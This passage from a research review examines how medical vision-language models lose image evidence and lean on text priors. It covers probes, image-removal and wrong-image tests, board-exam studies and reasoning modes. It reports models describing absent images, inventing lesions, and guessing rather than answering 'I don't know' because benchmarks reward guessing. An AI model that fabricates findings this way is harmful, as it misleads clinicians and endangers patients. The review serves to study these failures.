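*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) searched about 80,000 radiology images for pairs that an encoder fails to tell apart. It selected pairs to which BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical captions, gave nearly the same vector (a similarity of at least 0.9), but which DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, rated as clearly different (0.75 or less). For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a question whose correct answer differs between the two images, and a radiologist checked and revised the questions. The final set has 176 pairs.

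A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 18.75%, Claude 3 Opus 8.5% and the medical model LLaVA-Med 1.1%. According to the paper's abstract, every model scored below chance, but in its results table Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.5%.

GPT-4o's answers contain some information, even though its score looks worse than guessing. It usually failed to distinguish the two images in a pair. In 132 pairs it gave the same answer to both, so it got one right and one wrong. In the other 44 pairs it was right about both images 33 times, or three times out of four, and wrong about both 11 times. GPT-4o's encoder is not public, so we can't be sure that it confuses the same images as BiomedCLIP. Some of the questions may just be hard.

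*DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026) tried to improve the same models' results by having them compare each image with three reference images. GPT-4o's score on pairs rose from 18.75% to 27.8%, but its accuracy on individual images slipped from 56.3% to 55.1%, so the gain is weak evidence that the missing detail was there all along. The method mostly led GPT-4o to give different answers to the two images in a pair more often. It now did so in about half of the pairs, which is the rate expected from random guessing.

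*un²CLIP* (2025) describes a similar test for ordinary photographs, with 135 pairs that the original CLIP confuses, in nine categories that include orientation and relative position. Further training aimed at visual detail raised the encoders' average scores, so at least part of the weakness comes from their training.

### What the projection layer can lose

The projection layer does not necessarily lose information. In the small chest X-ray system described at the start, it doubles the length of each vector, a calculation that can normally be reversed. The system does lose detail if it also merges neighbouring patches to save tokens.

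The language model may also be unable to use what the image encoder sends it. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that CLIP training fits the image encoder to a text encoder, which developers then discard. The projection layer has to connect the image encoder to a different language model, one the encoder was not trained to produce vectors for. The paper proposes training the encoder to give a fixed language model the information it needs to write medical reports.

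The language model can make up for some of this loss. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three general-purpose models, so each patch's vector carried less information about its surroundings. The language models largely recovered the lost performance on their test. A small fault early on may therefore do little harm to the final answer.

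### Evidence that arrives but goes unused

Researchers test what information a model's internal vectors contain by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes those vectors as input. If the probe can distinguish films with a pneumothorax from films without one, the vectors contain information about pneumothorax, regardless of the model's answer.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* applied this test to the two models that answered "no" to every question about pneumothorax. Its probes read the last layer of the language model, just before the answer. The table gives the results as AUC, where 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive film above a random negative one. The detection rates and AUCs are for films that radiologists had outlined.

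| Model | Pneumothoraces detected | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 47% | 0.89 |
| Lingshu-7B | 86% | 0.85 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.72 |

Some of the evidence passed through the encoder, the projection layer and the whole language model without affecting the answer. The evidence was also weaker than in the models that detected the disease, so these two models both had weaker evidence and failed to use some of it. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so the basic design does not prevent detection. In a layer-by-layer comparison on another collection, the signal in Qwen2.5-VL was strongest in the first layer and then faded, while in Lingshu it was strongest near the last layer.

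A probe can pick up something other than the disease, such as the chest drain that many patients with a pneumothorax have. On the other collection, Lingshu's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.60 when the researchers removed positive films with a visible drain. The outlined films may have the same problem. The researchers consider them free of it because each one shows a real pneumothorax, but a patient can have both a pneumothorax and a drain, so the probe may still have relied partly on the drain.

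Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, compared MedGemma-4B with its encoder, MedSigLIP. On four sets of skin photographs, they got better results by choosing the disease name that best matched the encoder's vector than by asking the full model, with a gap of 7.7 to 13.2 percentage points. The comparison is fair because neither method used labelled examples from those sets.

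The probes used on scans had an advantage over MedGemma because they were trained on a few labelled images. MedGemma sorted chest X-rays into five classes with 36.1% accuracy, and a probe with eight examples per class reached 59.3%. On abdominal CT images from 11 organ classes, MedGemma scored 21.4% and the probe 71.5%. With only one example per class, the probe did worse than MedGemma on chest X-rays (24.6%) but still much better on CT (49.2%).

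The same study measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. On skin photographs, the image received 2.85% of MedGemma's attention when the model answered directly and 3.98% when the prompt asked it to describe the image first. Attention to the image also rose by 30% to 40% on the radiology sets. These figures are averages over the whole reply, and a reply that includes a description draws more on the image, so the rise does not show that the model relied more on the image when it chose the diagnosis. A small share of attention can also be enough to convey the detail that decides the diagnosis.

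A probe can get some answers right from the question alone, so it needs a control without the image. *MedProb* (2026) tested a probe on Llama 3.2 both ways. On the SLAKE questions, the probe was right 82.4% of the time with the image and 67.2% without it. On VQA-RAD, another set of radiology questions, the figures were 76.0% and 68.4%. Most of the probe's accuracy thus came from the question, and the image added about 15 points on SLAKE and 8 on VQA-RAD.

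General-purpose models outside medicine show the same gap between the information the encoder captures and the answers the model gives. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 images that researchers could alter with little effect on Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on the encoders of six models could tell altered from unaltered images 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' answers seldom changed. The paper subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This overstates the difference because a probe with no information would be right half the time.

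*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) traced image information through the layers of several general-purpose models. On object-outlining tasks, the information grew richer over the first two thirds of the language model and then declined steeply.

### Tracing an answer about left and right

A probe shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tested this use directly with simple drawn scenes. They ran a model on two versions of a scene, with two objects swapped in the second, then copied internal vectors from one run into the other. If the answer changed from "left" to "right", those vectors had influenced it.

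Copying worked best at the image tokens in early layers, at the words naming the objects in the question in middle layers, and at the last token before the answer in late layers. A model thus seems to look up where each object is, attach that position to the object's name and then compare the two names. A failure at any of these stages could lead the model to name the wrong side.

The position of an object was also stored outside the patches that showed it. Copying all the image tokens changed the answer in 51% to 69% of cases, depending on the model and averaged over layers. Copying only the tokens for the objects and their rows or columns changed it in 5% to 34%. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) also found in *Where To Look?* that the image tokens with the most influence on an answer often lie outside the object in question. This fits the earlier finding that models answered questions about scans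 less accurately when they were given only a crop of the relevant organ.

Other studies of general-purpose models have found weaknesses in more than one place. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) traced some spatial errors to the model attaching wrong positions to objects' names, and attributed these errors to either a weak image encoder or a poor connection between the encoder and the language model. *Attention in Space* (2026) found that few of a model's attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights, specialise in spatial tasks. Disabling these specialised heads lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised it.

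In these drawn scenes, "left" means the viewer's left, so Song's experiments do not cover the conversion to the patient's side that scans require. The best clue for scans comes from Wolf and colleagues' test with markers on CT slices. GPT-4o could compare the positions of two letters but did much worse when the question also named the organs. Its encoder had evidently recorded where the letters were, so the failure arose after that stage.

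### Separating reading from writing

With closed models, researchers can supply the correct findings as text and measure how much the answers improve. *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for chest X-rays, mainly with GPT-4o. On 300 studies from the MIMIC-CXR collection, the model had an F1 score of 0.16, where 1 is perfect, for identifying which of 14 conditions each film showed. When it wrote the report's conclusion directly from the film, the conditions it mentioned scored 0.12. That score rose to 0.88 when the researchers gave the model the correct list of conditions.

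The jump confirms that GPT-4o's main difficulty was reading the films, but it is weak evidence of how well the model writes. The grading software looked for the same conditions that the prompt had listed, so copying the list would score well. In a better test of the writing, two radiologists judged an earlier GPT-4 model's conclusions clinically usable in 36 of 50 cases when it was given the correct conditions, compared with 46 of 50 for a small Llama 2 model trained on radiology reports. Even with the correct conditions listed, GPT-4o's conclusions still contained statements that no one could infer from the film, such as comparisons with earlier examinations, at a rate of 0.43, down from 0.59 without the list.

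Jiang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's labels were independent of what the films showed. They grouped films by true condition and compared the labels GPT-4o gave each group. For the five most common conditions, a chi-squared test found no difference between the groups (the statistic was 5.3, when unrelated labels would average about 16). The statistic is oddly low, which may be because a film with several conditions belongs to several groups and makes them look alike. In a second test, 5 of 12 comparisons did show a link between GPT-4o's labels and the true condition. So GPT-4o read the films badly, but its labels probably depended on them to some extent.

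Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. On the full MedThinkVQA test set, Claude 4.6 Opus chose the right diagnosis in 57.2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 54.9%. Two clinicians scored 77.1% on a sample of 96 cases. In a separate test on 200 cases, adding a radiologist's written summary of the findings to the images raised GPT-5's accuracy by 42 percentage points, nearly doubling it, and MedGemma-27B's by 41.5. When the models wrote their own summaries first, accuracy fell, by 12.5 points for MedGemma.

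The expert summaries probably helped too much, because the experts who wrote them knew the diagnosis. In the paper's example, a patient with mirrored organs, the summary includes the correct answer, situs inversus totalis. The researchers removed cases in which the patient's history gave away the diagnosis, but they describe no such check for the summaries. Some of the 42 points may therefore come from summaries that gave away the answer.

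The researchers split the models' explanations into steps and had GPT-5 judge each step to see where the models went wrong. A step could have more than one kind of error.

| Steps examined | Faulty steps | Error in reading images | Error in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, judged by GPT-5 | 1,509 | 63.6% | 38.6% |
| Critical to the diagnosis, judged by GPT-5 | 182 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 50 cases, judged by two medical experts | 44 | 77.3% | 22.7% |

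The abstract attributes over 70% of errors to reading images and combining evidence across them, but only the experts' sample supports that figure. The experts' 77.3% is based on 44 faulty steps and is compatible with a true share from about 63% to 87%, so it doesn't contradict GPT-5's lower figures. In all three analyses, most of the errors occurred in reading the images. The analyses cannot show whether the encoder lost the evidence or the language model failed to use it, because both failures would look the same in a written explanation.

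## How expectations from text produce findings that are not in the image

A language model has to write something even when it gets little usable evidence from the image, so it relies on its expectation of what usually comes next in similar text. Researchers call this expectation a language prior. Reports that mention an enlarged heart often also mention fluid around the lungs, so a model trained on thousands of them may add the fluid whether or not the image shows any.

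### Weighing the prior against the image

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reader would combine the two sources:

odds of the finding, given image and text = [P(image | finding) / P(image | no finding)] × odds of the finding, given the text alone

The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, compares how likely this image would be with and without the finding. A ratio far below 1 means the image is strong evidence against the finding. When the ratio is close to 1, the image provides little evidence either way, and the answer depends almost entirely on the prior.

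Suppose a chest film shows no pleural effusion. The ratio might be 0.05 for a reader who sees this clearly and 0.8 for a model that gets only a faint signal from the same film. The table shows how likely each would consider an effusion, starting from two different patient histories. All the numbers are invented.

| Patient history | Before the image | Clear view (ratio 0.05) | Faint signal (ratio 0.8) |
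|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check-up | 10% | 0.6% | 8% |
| Heart failure, short of breath | 60% | 7% | 55% |

A 55% chance would justify a cautious sentence in the report. But a model that always writes the most likely statement would report an effusion for every patient like the second. A model that chooses between the two statements in proportion to their probability would report one for 55 in 100 such patients. In either case, the report might not show that the image had contributed almost nothing.

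Nobody programmed these models to apply Bayes' rule, and they may give the prior more or less weight than they should. But researchers can use the formula to design tests for a prior. If they remove the image, only the prior is left. They can also change the text but keep the image to see whether the prior overrides the evidence, or change the image but keep the text to see how much weight the model gives the evidence.

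### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, a 2026 Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. The questions came from 20 categories in medicine, science, geography and other fields, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark tests, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

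The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, including a chest X-ray and a brain MRI, 200 times each. Because there was no image to influence them, the answers show the model's prior for that prompt fairly directly. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but far more answers named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A prior this skewed towards disease would lead to fabricated findings on normal scans whenever the image had little influence. The prompt may account for some of the skew, since asking for a diagnosis suggests that there is something to diagnose.

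This intervention shows that text alone is enough to produce detailed findings. It doesn't show how often expectations from text override the image when the model has a real scan, because a missing image differs from an unclear one. Asadi and colleagues describe their explanation of the mechanism as inferential.

They also found that GPT-5.1 answered fewer benchmark questions correctly when they told it that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. A test that tells the model the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much it can get from the text. They suggest that the model works in two different ways, and that it picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if there were an image.

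### Radiology exams without the images

Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, gave eight models 233 questions from Japan's board examination for radiologists, once with the images and once without. Each question had five answer options. Only members of the national radiology society can download the questions, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. OpenAI's o3 scored highest both times, at 72% with images and 67% without.

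*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to 327 questions and tested newer models. A model that does well on the text alone can gain fewer questions from the images, so the table's last column divides each model's net gain by the number of questions it missed without the images.

| Model | Study | Without images | With images | Gain as share of questions missed without images |
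|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 67% | 72% | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 59% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 59% | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 | 72% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | 70% | 77% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 74% | 85% | 43% |

The gains for o3 and GPT-5.1 were not statistically significant. The images may still have helped them, because o3's net gain of 12 questions is hard to distinguish from chance in a set this size. In the 2025 study, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got five fewer questions right with the images than without. Gemini 3 Pro clearly benefited. It scored 88% on the 2025 exam, higher than five newly certified radiologists (65% to 83%), who reconstructed their answers three months later.

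The text-only prompt in these studies told the models that they would get no images. If Asadi's result for GPT-5.1 applies here, the text may contribute even more than these scores suggest.

*Nature Medicine* published another stress test in June 2026. Topol (2026) announced it and wrote that frontier models were not ready for multimodal medical reasoning. The preprint *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe an earlier version of the test, so its figures may differ from the journal's. The Microsoft researchers used quiz cases from two medical journals, most with a short patient history. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) cases, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* cases, many of which a reader could solve from the text alone.

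The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image, such as a bare "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among the five options would score 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 and o3 both scored 37.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%.

The answer options seem to have given the models a clue. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with unrelated answers from other questions, GPT-5's score without images dropped to exactly 20%. The model may have memorised some of the published quizzes, or it may have learned how quiz writers choose wrong answers to go with a right one. Doctors who order a scan don't supply a list of options, so this kind of prior does more to inflate exam scores than to cause false findings in a clinic. When GPT-5 was given the images, the same change raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, so the model could use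 an image to rule out unrelated diagnoses.

Asadi and colleagues report that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when they took six benchmarks without the images or videos. Part of this is chance, since a model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with images would keep 71% of its score by guessing without them. They also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. Gemini 3 Pro is an exception in their own results on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 difficult medical questions. It scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points. GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them. Gemini's larger gain agrees with the Japanese results.

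### Wrong images and blank images

Giving a model the wrong image is a stricter test than giving it no image. Miki and colleagues gave three models questions from the 2025 exam paired with images from other questions on it.

| Model | Right images | No images | Wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 81% | 76% |

All three models did worse with the wrong images than with none, so the images affected their answers. But they still got about 70% to 75% of the questions right with images unrelated to the patient. Scores with the right and wrong images differed by only six questions out of 94 for GPT-5.1 and four for Claude.

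For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the original image with one that matched a different answer option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign of brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers.

The images also had a large influence on GPT-5's answers. If it had repeated its original answers, at most 16.7% would have been correct for the new images. It scored 51.7%, so it must have changed its answer to fit the new image in at least 35% of cases. The remaining errors may come from the prior, but some of the new images may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

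Models sometimes answered questions about cancer patients' scans better when the scans were removed. In *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from private radiology reports at the University of California, San Francisco, and replaced the scans with a blank image. The effect varied by model and organ. MedGemma-27B's score fell 29 percentage points on questions from liver CT reports, and GPT-5.2's fell 12 to 16 points on liver MRI. Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than 5 points on every set of report-based questions, including brain MRI, where it scored about 81% without seeing a scan.

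On a separate set of standardised questions about lung CT, Claude scored 56% with the scans and 73% without them. If it had relied only on its prior, the two scores would have been the same. The scans must therefore have changed some of its answers, and made more of them wrong than right.

The image format probably contributed, because the researchers tiled 144 slices into a single picture, leaving each slice at most about 128 pixels wide. Still, MedGemma's large loss on liver CT shows that such pictures can contain information a model can use.

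When a model gives the same answer with and without the image, it may still have read the image correctly and reached the diagnosis that the text already suggested. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. *Mirage Probes* examines this problem using a model's internal vectors.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares M(x, q), the model's answer to question q about image x, with M(∅, q), its answer with no image. The paper treats this comparison only as a proxy for whether the model ignores the image, and tests whether a probe can recover the resulting label from the model's internal vectors.

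### Right diagnoses, wrong descriptions

When a model's diagnosis is correct, the influence of its prior expectations can go unnoticed. Hayden and colleagues tested GPT-4V on 377 retired questions from an American exam for radiology residents. According to RSNA's *Vision-based ChatGPT Shows Deficits Interpreting Radiologic Images*, a 2024 news report on the study, the model correctly answered 81.5% of the 195 text-only questions but only 47.8% of the 182 questions with images. Unlike the Japanese studies, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the two sets contained different questions.

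In one published example, GPT-4V failed to mention an obvious lesion in the left adrenal gland and described a liver lesion that did not exist, but still chose the right answer. Chad Klochko, one of the researchers, called the model's tendency to reach correct diagnoses from incorrect readings of images "alarming". The news report has no figure for how often this happened. The pattern suggests the model took its answer from the question text or the options, but a lucky guess would look the same.

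Newer models still make this kind of error. In Miki's study, two radiologists gave 109 replies from four models low marks for image findings. They classified 47 of these (43%) as hallucinations, meaning the model described a lesion that wasn't in the image. Only three replies, all from GPT-5.1, contained no visible attempt to interpret the images.

In another question from that exam, a lung scan showed airflow and blood flow reduced in a similar pattern. All four models described the airflow as normal and diagnosed a mismatch between the two, the classic sign of a blood clot in the lung. A bias toward the textbook pattern could explain this, but four of the five radiologists also got the question wrong, so the images themselves may have been misleading.

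Two studies of GPT-4V in neuroradiology tried to separate the contributions of text and image. *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4(V)* (Schramm, Preis and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 30 difficult brain MRI cases, using seven combinations of the image, marks pointing to the abnormality, the medical history and a written description of the findings. The written description contributed most to diagnostic accuracy. This result is experimental, since the researchers varied the inputs themselves. But a radiologist's description supplies real evidence as well as expectations, so the result is better evidence of GPT-4V's difficulty in reading images than of the influence of its prior expectations.

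Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, instead asked the model how much it had relied on the images and on the text. GPT-4V diagnosed 22 of 29 cases correctly and, on average, attributed 66% of its decision to the images. The average was higher for wrong answers (77%) than for right ones (63%). If these percentages are accurate, they seem to suggest that the model relied too much on the images. But it generates them in the same way as the rest of its text, so they may have little to do with how it reached its diagnoses, and the study had no text-only or image-only condition to check them against.

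### Leading prompts and clinical history

The most direct evidence that text can override an image comes from tests with misleading hints. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two open models on 1,014 medical cases. The models' accuracy rose steadily as the text became more informative, while human accuracy on the images did not. Even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis made the models less accurate, and the drop was large in cases that a model had answered correctly from the image alone. Only the text changed in those cases, which shows that a suggestion can cause errors, though the models tested are now old.

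A prompt can also suggest disease without naming a diagnosis. One of the Stanford questions was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", which assumes there is a fracture. In the formula, such a question raises the prior odds. Asadi and colleagues did not compare such questions with neutral versions, so their results don't show how much the assumption adds. The emergency studies of GPT-4V and GPT-4o didn't test a neutral wording either.

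A patient's history has a similar effect, although it is usually true. In the two Aachen studies, adding the history reduced fabrications overall, but GPT-4V seldom recognised a normal image as normal when the complaint suggested disease. Both results come from changing the inputs, but the second comes from specially selected cases, so the size of the effect in ordinary patients is unclear.

### Common findings and earlier scans

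Models may also learn from their training data to expect certain findings. If a model has read many reports that mention effusions and few that mention broken ribs, it should be more likely to invent an effusion. The link between common and invented findings in *HalluCXR* fits this explanation, but the explanation is only inferred from a pattern of errors. Models may also easily confuse normal shadows with lung opacities and enlarged hearts, and the frequencies in one hospital's collection may not match those in the models' training data. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on data with different proportions of each finding.

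Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can learn to produce plausible findings from regularities in text alone. They trained a small language model that could not process images on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs. On unseen questions, it outperformed all the frontier models tested and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The experiment did not vary how common each finding was.

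Two other results suggest that models also learn patterns specific to particular datasets. In the Stanford study, naming the dataset in the prompt made models significantly more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 17 to 19 percentage points higher on standardised questions about public brain scans than on matching questions about private ones. The models may have been familiar with the public images, but the two groups of patients may also have differed in other ways. The Stanford result is more direct evidence because the study changed the prompt and measured the effect.

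Radiology reports also create expectations, because radiologists routinely compare a film with earlier ones, using phrases such as "unchanged since the previous study". A model that learns to write reports from single films sees these phrases without the earlier images, and may learn to write them for any patient. Jiang's study of GPT-4o and the Seoul study of report-writing models both found comparisons with earlier examinations that the models had no way of making. This explanation is plausible because a single film contains no evidence of change. But neither study altered the training reports to see whether the false comparisons disappeared, so their evidence for the cause is indirect.

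### No credit for "I don't know"

A model could avoid many fabricated findings by answering "I don't know". Models seldom do this, and one explanation is that most benchmarks give no credit for it. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 five-option questions and would do no better than chance on the other 40. A model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60, while one that guesses gets about 8 of them right and scores about 68, despite giving about 32 wrong answers. Training that rewards only correct answers would favour guessing for the same reason.

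In the Microsoft study, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions that required an image when the image was missing. This was far below chance because it often refused to answer. GPT-5 chose an option anyway and scored 37.7%. Refusing was the more appropriate response, but under this scoring it gave GPT-4o the lowest score of the five models with reported results.

Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", a sensible choice without the image. If the models had often chosen it in place of a lucky guess, their scores should have fallen. GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 45.7%. The paper describes an improvement across all models, but its results show that o3's score fell from 37.7% to 34.3%. Overall, the models seem mainly to have ruled out "Unknown" and chosen among the remaining options, though the scores alone don't show how often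 they chose it.

The wording of exam prompts can add to the pressure to answer, and changing it can affect whether a model abstains. Hirano's prompt required models to choose an answer even if they were not confident. One of the prompts in Hayden's study included a warning that failing to choose would count as incorrect. With a plainer prompt, GPT-4V declined to answer 120 questions, most of them with images, which the researchers had not seen it do in their initial tests.

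The evidence that training rewards cause fabricated findings is weaker, and for medical images the claim remains an inference. Asadi and colleagues found that some newer models described images that had not been provided more often than older versions did, and they suggest that training rewards models for taking the shortest route to a correct answer. The increase is consistent with that explanation, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways. A direct test would be to train the same vision-language model twice, once with credit for abstaining and once without, and compare how many findings each version invents.

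## Whether reasoning reduces these errors

Most leading models now reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes but also more opportunity to invent findings. Evidence often mixes three separate claims: that a given model makes fewer errors when it reasons, that newer models make fewer errors than older ones, and that the errors have gone away. A newer model may do better because of an improved image encoder, even if reasoning contributes nothing. A model may also make fewer errors when it reasons but still report disease on half of the normal images it receives.

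In September 2025, researchers at Ashoka University in India concluded in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that fabricated findings and wrong locations occur in models both with and without reasoning, but every model they tested had its reasoning mode switched on.

### Fifty difficult cases

Two radiologists chose 50 cases (24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 radiographs) from submissions by colleagues at several institutions. They looked for hard cases with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the images alone. In August 2025, the researchers gave the cases to each of five models three times through the models' public websites. They asked for only the single most specific diagnosis and provided no patient history. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read the same cases.

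| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The trainees' reported overall score is inconsistent with their separate scores on CT (57%), MRI (58%) and radiographs (53%), because it is lower than all three. Weighted by the number of cases, those scores average 56%. The radiologists' figures have a smaller mismatch, with a weighted average of 87% and a reported score of 83%, while the figures for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are consistent. The trainees beat every model on either figure, but the discrepancy matters for a later comparison with Gemini 3 Pro.

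The researchers also ran GPT-5 through OpenAI's API at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 10.5 seconds |
| Medium | 25% | 28.8 seconds |
| High | 26% | 65.6 seconds |

With 50 cases, one percentage point equals the half credit given for a single partly correct answer. GPT-5 therefore gained almost nothing from taking six times as long. But a true benefit of five or even ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a set this small. GPT-5 also reasoned at all three levels, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have done without reasoning.

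The paper lists a limit of 512 tokens per reply, but this probably did not restrict GPT-5's reasoning. If the limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer, it would be a serious flaw, because GPT-5 might have run out of tokens before it finished reasoning, and the three effort levels would hardly have differed. The response times make this unlikely. High-effort replies took six times as long as low-effort ones, and under such a limit GPT-5 would have written fewer than 8 tokens a second at high effort. The paper also describes the limit as a default that the researchers' script never set. However, it gives no token counts that would confirm the reasoning was unrestricted.

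### Mistakes in the reasoning text

The models answered with only a diagnosis, so the researchers looked for errors in the reasoning text. They sorted these into perceptual errors (missing, inventing or misplacing a finding), interpretive errors (drawing the wrong conclusion from a finding, or settling on a diagnosis too early) and communication errors (giving a conclusion that contradicts the findings). They illustrated each type with an example from GPT-5.

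| Error | What the image showed | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | A ureterocele, where the lower end of the ureter balloons into the bladder | Did not mention the ballooning |
| Invented finding | Normal kidneys in the same patient | Reported many cysts in both kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Wrong location | A parasitic cyst in the right atrium of the heart | Placed the cyst in the mediastinum, the central part of the chest |
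| Misinterpretation | A dislocated joint between the collarbone and the shoulder blade | Noticed the raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
| Early conclusion | Joubert syndrome, a brain malformation | Diagnosed a different disease from one affected area, the pons |
| Contradiction | An abnormal chest radiograph | Described overinflated lungs, then called the radiograph normal |

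The wrong-location example is mild, since GPT-5's description was too vague rather than false: the heart lies within the mediastinum. The ureterocele example is much clearer, because the invented cysts led directly to the wrong diagnosis.

The paper also reprints the reasoning of all five models on two cases. One patient had a Spigelian hernia, in which tissue pushes through the side of the abdominal wall, and the models gave five different wrong diagnoses. GPT-5 wrote that the patient had previously had an intussusception (a bowel obstruction in which one segment slides inside another) and Crohn's disease, although the model had received no patient history. On the same scan, o3's reasoning raised the question of whether a lesion on the right of the image was on the patient's left. It then compared a harmless cyst with cancer as explanations for a kidney lesion and called cancer "more likely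 on a diagnostic quiz", an unusually open use of expectations about the test to interpret a scan.

In the other case, a brain MRI showed a Dandy-Walker malformation, an underdeveloped cerebellum with a large fluid-filled space behind it. Claude Opus 4.1 first misread an arrow on the image as pointing to an abnormality in the corpus callosum, the bridge between the two halves of the brain, but then corrected the error and reached the right diagnosis. GPT-5 first described a nodule in the wall of the fluid-filled space and later retracted this finding, but still chose the wrong diagnosis. The other three models reached the right diagnosis.

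So a model can correct an invented or misplaced finding while reasoning, but two cases are too few to show how often that happens. The reprinted text may also be a poor record of how the models reached their answers, because it is short and looks like the summaries that AI companies display in place of the full reasoning.

### What the RadLE examples can prove

The RadLE researchers compared their results with Brin and colleagues' emergency study of GPT-4V, a model without a reasoning mode. They suggested that the errors are "prevalent across non-reasoning and reasoning frontier multimodal models". The examples show that a reasoning model can make both errors, but not how common the errors are, because nobody counted how often each type occurred.

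The two studies can't show whether the rates changed either. Brin and colleagues gave GPT-4V clear emergency images, about half of them normal, and asked it to describe them. RadLE included only difficult cases with a diagnosis, so it couldn't measure how often a model invents disease in healthy patients. The researchers could have found the same examples even if GPT-5 invented findings half as often as GPT-4V, or twice as often.

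The paper also argues that more reasoning may not fix these errors, because so many of them are perceptual. This is plausible and consistent with GPT-5's flat scores across effort levels. But without a count of the errors at each level, we can't tell whether high effort removed some invented findings and added others.

### The same model with and without reasoning

A better test changes the reasoning mode but keeps the model and images the same. *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy* (Sivri, Ozden and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 radiographs from an open anatomy atlas. The researchers coloured and numbered 196 structures, and each model had to match the numbers to anatomical names. Two anatomists graded the answers.

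| Model | Normal mode | Thinking mode | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 60.7% | 77.6% | +16.9 points | 0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7% | 85.7% | +3.0 points | 0.599 |
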